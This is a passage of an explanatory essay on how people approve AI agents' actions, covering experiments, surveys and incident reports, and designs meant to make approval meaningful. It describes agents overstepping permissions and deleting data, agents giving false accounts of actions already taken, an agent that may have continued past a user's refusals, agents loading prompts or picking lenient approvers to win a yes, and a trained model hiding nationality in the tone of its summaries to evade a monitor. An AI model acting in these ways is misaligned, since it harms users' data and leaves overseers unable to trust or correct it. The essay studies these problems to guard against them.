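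Fatigue doesn't explain the gap either. People with their own rules answered 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and spent about nine seconds on each instead of about eight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that asking a tiring reviewer more often can make a system less safe. That may be true over hundreds of prompts, but in Yan's short session the people who answered the most prompts let through the least overreach. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed the rules had already dealt with the worst requests, but Yan's experiment can't identify the reason.

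Another result comes closer to testing endorsement. Before the simulation, participants said how an assistant should handle eight situations. Those with their own rules later received 56 prompts for overreach actions that matched situations where they had answered "never", and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, but the prompts also left out that nobody had requested the action. For example, the earlier question described reading private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the prompt read only "Read your private messages".

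Approving overreach is not always a mistake. The high approval rates for the assistant's offer to call the airport suggest that many people were glad of it. Without the airport call, the three approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the call does not explain the differences between the designs.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Yan initially assigned people at random, but later recruited more participants only for the group that wrote rules. The result was similar before the extra recruitment, when that group had 16 people. It blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The difference from the group with an AI reviewer was 14.5 points in the full sample, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The analysis of approval rates was exploratory, as Yan had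 not committed to it before collecting the data. The session took about eleven minutes and put nobody's money, messages or files at risk.

### How software practitioners decide

People who work with agents every day describe a more selective approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Practitioners reported that they rarely work out everything a command will do and instead consider how much it could affect, how risky it looks, whether it fits the task, how familiar the agent is and where it is running.

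Of the people surveyed, 98% were more willing to grant permission to read than other kinds of permission, and 82% were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 67% were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Sixty-two percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of their computer.

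These rules of thumb let people save their attention for requests that look dangerous. About three-quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain wider privileges. But an agent can avoid this closer check with a request that looks routine, such as the one to cancel the old backup plan.

Many practitioners admitted to reading less of the permission requests than they should. A third skimmed them, a third had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver some work, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

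Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow without a prompt. If a user clicked Allow forty times because she was in a hurry, such a system could count each click as evidence that she wanted the action, and stop prompting her.

Seventy per cent of the volunteers who answered the survey said they paid close attention to permissions, while fewer than 14% of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. The two groups differed, and practitioners may well be more careful with their own files. But people who click without noticing cannot report how often they do it, so the survey probably understates the problem.

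A refusal can also be less effective than it seems. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's programming agent Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach still respected his refusals. A log of that session would contain several refusals followed by no further requests, whether the agent had given up on the idea or found a way to carry it out without asking.

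### What incident reports add

Surveys and experiments don't show how often weak approval leads to damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked for the effects of weak approval in 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrations of an attack and 83 were weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

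Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. Some reports fall into both groups.

In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project folder. The permission prompt showed a dense line of code and a button to allow the command "sed -i" from then on. This command edits files in place, so clicking the button would have allowed many more edits than the one the user wanted. She would have had to understand both the code and how much the button allowed to see the problem.

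Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, and the users in 80 reports had stopped checking individual actions. But these users had already given up on prompts, so their cases don't show what happens when a tired person clicks through them. The reports also can't show how often approval fails, because people post about deleted files but have little reason to post when they read a prompt and refuse in time.

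Failures in the software that connects the model to the computer contributed to 218 reports, more than user review did, and the model's errors contributed to 168. In many of these cases, a better approver would have helped only if the system had requested approval and shown what the command would do.

### Prompts in products and in research

Commercial products rely heavily on people answering permission prompts, while researchers mostly try to avoid the prompts. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only three depended on the user to judge actions as they came up, but four of the five commercial agents they tested did so at least some of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the products they examined ask for approval during a task, while only five of the academic papers in their survey included a way to do so.

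Twelve of the 21 proposals try to reduce users' effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting what they would allow. Eleven give the rules a precise mathematical or logical form, and twelve enforce them without leaving the decision to an AI model. No proposal fully combines all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allow.

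Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and users could not grant that permission in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they found no permission settings, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. A user who had answered every prompt in the chat could easily assume that the same protection applied in the browser.

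Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts can create the appearance of control even as users lose actual control. Yan's participants felt in control whether they approved 40% or 67% of the overreach they saw, which shows how this might happen. A company that evaluates its permission system by asking users how much control they feel could therefore miss a large difference in protection. Michael and Roesner tested the products only from the outside, so they can't say how common each problem is, and some of the products may have changed since.

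### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Someone who stops approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is a stretch of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions.

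Anthropic suggests that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. A beginner approves each step, so she seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, a user who approves everything may be ignoring the prompts because she gets better information from watching the agent's output. Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners gives this explanation some support. In it, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, though 40% let agents run with little active monitoring.

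The interruption figures are weaker evidence of vigilance than they appear. Someone who has turned off prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so she has to interrupt it instead. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither category shows how often users stopped a harmful action. People who complete 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start, in which case experience did not change their behaviour.

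Interrupting an agent works only if the user notices the problem in time and can still undo the damage. It is useful when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting a report in the wrong style. It would probably not have saved the PocketOS database, which disappeared in nine seconds. The office manager could watch the agent cancel the old backup plan without realising anything had gone wrong.

The fatigue and monitoring explanations can both be true, even of the same person. A programmer might skim prompts about files she can easily restore and watch closely when the agent works on a live system. Approval and interruption rates can't show whether either explanation is true. To test them, researchers could plant a harmful action in sessions with and without prompts and measure how often users stop it before it takes effect.

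### Looking for an agent that aims for weak approval

In these studies, people approved actions they had not properly considered, but the studies do not show agents trying to obtain such approvals. Yan wrote the assistant's requests in advance, and Anthropic's researchers chose the dangerous commands. The incident reports mostly describe agents that misunderstood a task, ignored an instruction or followed one planted by an attacker. In 11% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it gave a false account of what had happened, but this was deception about an action already taken, not an attempt to get permission for one.

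Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A designer would want this from an agent that recognises when it is uncertain. It does not suggest that Claude is rewarded when users say yes, or that it words its questions to get a yes.

The Singapore Consensus cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries. In such attacks, the goal of getting approval would come from an attacker. Nobody has yet reported a deployed agent that learned such tactics by being rewarded for approvals.

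*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether an agent's messages become more confident, longer or easier to skim as its user shows signs of tiredness. Such a pattern would suggest that the agent is responding to the user's tiredness, but the agent may also write more confidently by the fiftieth request simply because it has done more work. Bringing in a fresh approver halfway through would help separate these explanations. If the agent went back to fuller, more cautious requests for the new approver and became brief again as she tired, it would probably be responding to her.

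Such a study needs the text of every request, the answer, and how long the answer took. Few teams keep records nearly this detailed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use programming agents, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

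## Ways to make a yes mean more, and their limits

A company that deploys an approval-seeking agent can change the request, the approver or the reward. The easiest remedies are rules about the request and the approver, but each addresses only some of the five routes to a yes without genuine endorsement.

| Rule | Wording | Omission | Timing | Choice of person | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
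| Someone else fixes the wording | Blocks | Partly | No | No | No |
| A rule picks the approver | No | No | No | Blocks | Partly |
| A limit on requests | No | No | No | No | Mostly |
| A wait before the yes takes effect | No | No | Mostly | No | No |
| The approver writes her reasons first | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

These rules leave the reward as it was, so an agent that can no longer gain by one route still gains by another.

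### Taking the wording away from the agent

Suppose the company writes one standard form for all changes of supplier. It has boxes for the old price, the new price, the notice period and the place where the supplier stores data, followed by two equal buttons, "Switch" and "Stay". The agent fills in the boxes but cannot add sentences of its own. The form will still have some bias, but a fixed one that the company can measure.

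The form was designed for software licences, so it has no box for how long a backup provider keeps old file versions. If the agent compares a provider with a long notice period and one with a short file history, the office manager will see the long notice period but not the short file history. Training on approvals would then favour proposals whose drawbacks fall outside the form, even though the agent fills in every box correctly. A box marked "What can't the company undo?" would help, but somebody has to fill it in. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built could trace where a file came from, but it is harder to work out what a contract leaves out.

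People stop reading a form soonest when it never changes. To counter this, the company can vary the colours and layout, provided the agent doesn't choose the variation.

### What data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires more for consent than a logged click. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The request must be in plain language and separate from other matters, and silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. A person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The GDPR covers personal data, so it would not normally determine whether an office manager's yes to a supplier is valid, but a company could apply the same conditions to such approvals.

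Requiring consent to be specific would stop a click about a newsletter from covering the backup plan. It would not help when a plan is split into four steps, since each of the four requests is specific. Requiring consent to be freely given rules out holding up the payroll run until she answers. Easy withdrawal is the most useful addition because it limits the harm of a careless yes. Some agents lack it. Michael and Roesner, for example, could not revoke a folder permission in Claude Cowork. But withdrawal works only for permissions that continue. Under the GDPR, it does not undo what a company lawfully did beforehand, and no rule can restore file versions that a provider has erased. For the backup contract, the company would have to keep a way to reverse the decision, for example by paying the old provider for one more month.

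Disclosing an agent's incentive may not be enough to make consent informed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping chats in which a language model promoted sponsored products. When the model was free to persuade, about 61% of people chose a sponsored product. When those products were labelled "Sponsored" and people were warned that the chat would promote some of them, 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding the line "This agent earns a point if you approve" to a permission prompt might have as little effect. But shopping differs from granting permission, and an approver who answers to an employer may take such a warning more seriously.

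The law's record with cookie banners is also discouraging, since few of the banners Nouwens and colleagues examined met even the minimum legal requirements. The websites chose and configured those banners and gained from each acceptance. A company that deploys an agent is better placed to enforce the conditions, because it can build them into software that the agent cannot edit.

### Choosing the approver and the moment by rule

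If the company sends every backup contract to the head of IT, the agent can't pick the sales director. Under the probabilities used earlier for the five possible approvers, the head of IT agrees to 90% of good changes and 10% of harmful ones. His yes raises the chance that a change is good from 50% to 90%, while a yes from someone picked at random raises it to 72%. But picking at random spares the company from having to work out who knows most about each subject.

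Both methods need a second rule to protect them. If requests are routed by category, an agent may still be able to send one to the office manager by writing "office costs" in the subject line, so the category should come from the contract itself. If approvers are chosen at random, the agent must not be able to cancel a refused request and draw again. An agent that may draw three times gets a yes to a harmful change 74% of the time, compared with 36% for a single draw.

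*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, adds that the person who oversees an action should not benefit from its approval. That would exclude the finance director, who asked for lower software costs.

A limit on requests protects the approver's attention, but it also affects what the agent asks about. An agent that may send five requests a day and earns a point for each approval does best by sending the five most likely to be approved, which may not include the most important one. It can also put twenty actions into one broad request. The company can avoid the first problem by listing the steps that always need approval and applying the limit only to the rest. For the second, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together. This suits document edits, which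 don't take effect until the reviewer accepts them. It would also have put the four backup steps on one screen, provided the agent prepared the switch without carrying it out.

A waiting period deals with requests that arrive at ten to six on a Friday. European consumers similarly have fourteen days to cancel most online purchases. How well the wait works depends on what happens if the office manager does nothing. Suppose she approves 40% of requests on a weekday morning and 55% on Friday evening, and would reject the extra 15% if she looked again on Monday. If the switch goes ahead only after a second click on Monday, the agent gains nothing by asking on Friday. If it goes ahead unless she objects, and she looks again at one request in five, approval falls only to 52%. The second click means another prompt for her, however, and if urgent requests were exempt, the agent would learn to call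 its requests urgent.

### Making the approver think first

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose several ways to make people think before they approve. In one, the approver records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which keeps the recommendation from anchoring her judgement and leaves a record others can examine. In another, the system shows the approver a question at a high-stakes moment, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

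Before the office manager sees the backup request, she might be asked, "What does the company need from a backup provider?" If she writes that the lawyers may want last spring's contract, the thirty-day retention limit will stand out when she reaches it. If the request omits the limit, a colleague can at least compare her answer with the provider's contract. But she may write "cheap and reliable", which is a reasonable answer but doesn't help with either check. By the fortieth request, she may be pasting in the same answer each time.

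The agent should not see what she writes, because a statement of what she cares about is what it would need to choose the argument most likely to persuade her. Training on both her notes and her clicks would teach it how the two are related.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi tested none of this, but others have tested related designs. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make a series of decisions with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. The experiment studied advice rather than permission, and it was too short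 to show whether the effect lasts over weeks of use.

Dislike of such designs matters for training, and also because users can often switch them off. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a loop in which tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, developers count those approvals as success, and the next version of the agent produces more output of that kind. Rules about the request and the approver slow this loop, but to break it, a developer has to change how training uses the approvals.

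### Removing credit for influence on the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes some parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, as "delicate". Designers find it hard to say what they want for these parts, and an agent can easily do harm by influencing them on purpose. A path-specific objective rewards the agent for its action's effects on the outcome, except for effects that pass through the delicate part.

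To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action, ā, and works out what the delicate part, Z, would have been if the agent had taken it. The agent's real action, a, then gets the score

U(a, Z_ā)

in which everything follows from the real action except Z, which keeps its default value.

In the first test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent scores each plan as though the person were still on the short path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

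For the office agent, the delicate part could be the manager's answer, and the default action could be a plain prompt, to which she says yes 40% of the time. The loaded prompt would get a yes 70% of the time, but the calculation uses her answer to the plain one, so both prompts score 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The same calculation removes the gain from omission, timing, repetition and choice of approver, provided the default settles all of them. If the default prompt went out on Friday evenings, every score would depend on how she answers on Friday evenings.

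The agent can still gain by finding a better provider. One worth 12 points instead of 10 would raise the score to 5.4. But the agent gains nothing by explaining that provider well, a weakness this method shares with Armstrong's compensation for changed goals. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals, including uninfluenceable learning and decoupled approval, amount to special cases of their own proposal.

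The second test simulated a service that recommends articles. Users grew more interested in whatever the service showed them, so an ordinary system had an incentive to make their tastes narrower and easier to predict. Path-specific training slowed this drift but did not stop it, and sacrificed little accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

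Farquhar and colleagues explain the result by saying that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. An approver's attention is unlikely to be stable, because forty honest prompts wear it down whether or not the agent gains from that. A path-specific office agent would therefore still need a limit on requests.

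The score is also hard to calculate. Once the office manager has read the loaded prompt, nobody can observe what she would have said to the plain one. Farquhar and colleagues note that when effects unfold over more than one step, experiments cannot measure them, even in principle, without further assumptions. A simulated user can supply the missing answer, but the quality of the agent's incentives then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

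### Rewarding each step by foresight

*MONA* describes a method from Google DeepMind, also led by Sebastian Farquhar, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that arrive later. If the four-step backup plan ends in a switch worth 10 points, training reinforces the first step, opening a trial account, because it led there. Under MONA each step earns only its own immediate reward plus a score from an overseer, who predicts how useful the step will be without waiting to see what happens:

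r(MONA) = r(immediate) + r(approval)

The later 10 points are never added to the trial account. The agent also gains nothing on Monday from harmless prompts that make the manager careless by Thursday.

One of the three tests resembles the problem of loaded wording. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning avoided mentioning nationality but still used it, by conveying it through the tone of its summaries. It described the same teacher's finances as a favourable sign when she was Welsh and as a cause for concern when she was English. The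 model trained with MONA did not do this, and its score stayed at the level it could reach without using nationality.

In a variation, the researchers calculated the approval score by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right loan decision. The summariser began slanting its summaries again. The frozen copy could not learn to cooperate, but a summary's tone still swayed it, and the summariser learned to use that. An office manager who reads an agent's summary is in much the same position as the frozen copy, which is a reason to base the approval score on a prediction and never on whether she says yes.

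MONA does not block most of the five routes, because most of them need only one step. An agent can drop the file history from the prompt, or send the prompt to the sales director, in a single action that is rewarded immediately. The paper says that the method cannot prevent flattery within a single reply, and that an agent still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its action. It advises designers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. It also predicts some loss of ability, since the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In early 2025 it recommended the method for future systems, not for those then in use.

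Short horizons may remove a useful restraint. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but later loses the site its users' trust. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further may not. Similarly, an office agent whose training covered a whole year might learn that a manager who feels tricked will refuse every later request. Under MONA, the overseer has to foresee that loss of trust and rate the prompt lower. But Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system with a long enough horizon will change what a person wants whenever the changed person would give it higher average ratings.

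### Paying only for a yes that survives

To test for endorsement, a company can also make the agent's reward depend on whether people still say yes when the question is reworded fairly. After the office manager clicks Allow, a separate program shows another person a question that the agent did not write: "Should the company give up eleven months of old file versions to save $400 a month?" The switch goes ahead only if both people say yes.

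Suppose, as before, that the office manager would endorse the switch 40% of the time. The plain prompt gets a yes only in those cases, and the loaded prompt also gets one in another 30% of cases. The second person says yes to 90% of the switches the office manager would endorse and 10% of the rest. A completed switch scores 10, and a refusal by the office manager scores 1.

| What the reward counts | Plain prompt | Loaded prompt |
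|---|---|---|
| Her yes alone | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| A confirmed yes; an overturned yes scores 1 | 4.24 | 4.51 |
| A confirmed yes; an overturned yes scores −2 | 4.12 | 3.58 |

Confirmation alone removes nine-tenths of the loaded prompt's advantage. That advantage reverses only if an overturned yes scores below 0, which makes it worse for the agent than a refusal.

Few companies would ask two people about everything. If the program checks one approval in ten, an overturned yes must score below −90 to have the same effect. The second person must also be hard to mislead. Suppose he approves 60% of the switches that she would not endorse, perhaps because the agent has been sending the whole office cheerful messages about savings. An overturned yes must then score below −12.5, even if the program checks every approval.

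The program chooses whom to ask and when, so the agent can't. Rewording the question exposes a yes that depended on the original wording. Omissions are harder to catch, because whoever writes the second question has to know about the thirty-day limit. If the question is only "Should we change backup provider?", both people will miss the limit. Schuman and Presser's finding that combining several questions did not solve the problem of wording is another reason for caution, although they were measuring opinions, not checking an interested party's request.

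Asking the office manager herself a second time would be closer to the definition of endorsement than asking a colleague, who may disagree with her for good reasons of his own. But it would not detect influence that lasts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people whom the model had steered towards a sponsored product could give it up for cash, and they valued their product at least as highly as people who had chosen without persuasion. Either the model had helped them find something they liked, or it had changed what they liked, and asking again would not reveal which. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on this reward, so its effect on a real model is unknown.

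### Strawberries and heroin

Armstrong compares a conversation in which an AI talks someone into eating strawberries with one in which it talks her into taking heroin. Suppose that in both cases she refuses at first, agrees after the conversation, and is glad afterwards. Most people would call the first conversation persuasion and the second manipulation, even though her answers are the same in both.

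A rule based on her earlier judgement forbids both, and one based on her later judgement allows both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the general problem with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob objects at first and gives the AI minus 100 points, but once converted he gives it 100 points for every further dose. An AI that maximises the total of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him if it has at least three rounds. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe a change that most people would welcome, so someone has to distinguish the two cases on other grounds.

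One way to make a yes mean more is to restrict how an agent may seek it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports that philosophers have often defined manipulation as influence that is neither coercion nor simply rational persuasion. Under that definition, a ban on manipulation would let an agent give facts and arguments but not flatter or frighten. But some influence that gives no reasons seems acceptable, such as a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet that tells smokers nothing new. A red banner reading "You will lose last year's files" works partly by alarm, and the office manager would probably be grateful for it. Arguments can also do harm. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens to people's usual intuitions if a pleasant ten-minute conversation can brainwash someone.

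Another approach is to compare what a person does with what she really wants. Mindermann and Armstrong describe behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An informative advertisement helps her act on her reward function, while a manipulative one pushes her behaviour away from it. If we knew her reward function, we could detect the manipulation as a gap between what she wants and what she does. But the same behaviour also fits a perfectly rational person who now wants something else.

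*Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests a test that does not require knowing what the person wants. If an AI is trying hard to shape someone's values, a small change in the AI's goal should produce a large change in the person. A company could test this with two copies of its agent, one rewarded when office managers switch backup provider and the other when they stay. If the managers end up firmly in favour of whichever option their copy preferred, their agreement reflects the agent's goal more than the merits of the options. The test is practical, and it resembles an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues told models to promote the option the models had not recommended. But it would also flag an honest adviser whom people trust completely, because they would follow the adviser either way.

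The most cautious answer is to forbid influence unless nobody could object to it. Carroll and colleagues define a policy, π, as unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every reward function, θ, that the person might come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

This protects Bob, since his present self would rather the AI did nothing. It also protects the woman who doesn't want heroin, but it denies her the strawberries. All eight definitions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare either allow some influence that people would object to or are so cautious that inaction is often the only permitted choice. Such caution is a serious drawback in a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use because they want to change.

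They do not conclude that the problem is hopeless. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change, without a theory of which wishes count. But unlike a friend, the agent is rewarded for each yes, and its designer has to write down a rule. A strict ban on influencing the office manager's answer would stop the agent from leaving the thirty-day limit out of its prompt to get a yes. It would also stop the agent from mentioning the limit if she was about to approve the switch without knowing about it, because that information would change her mind.
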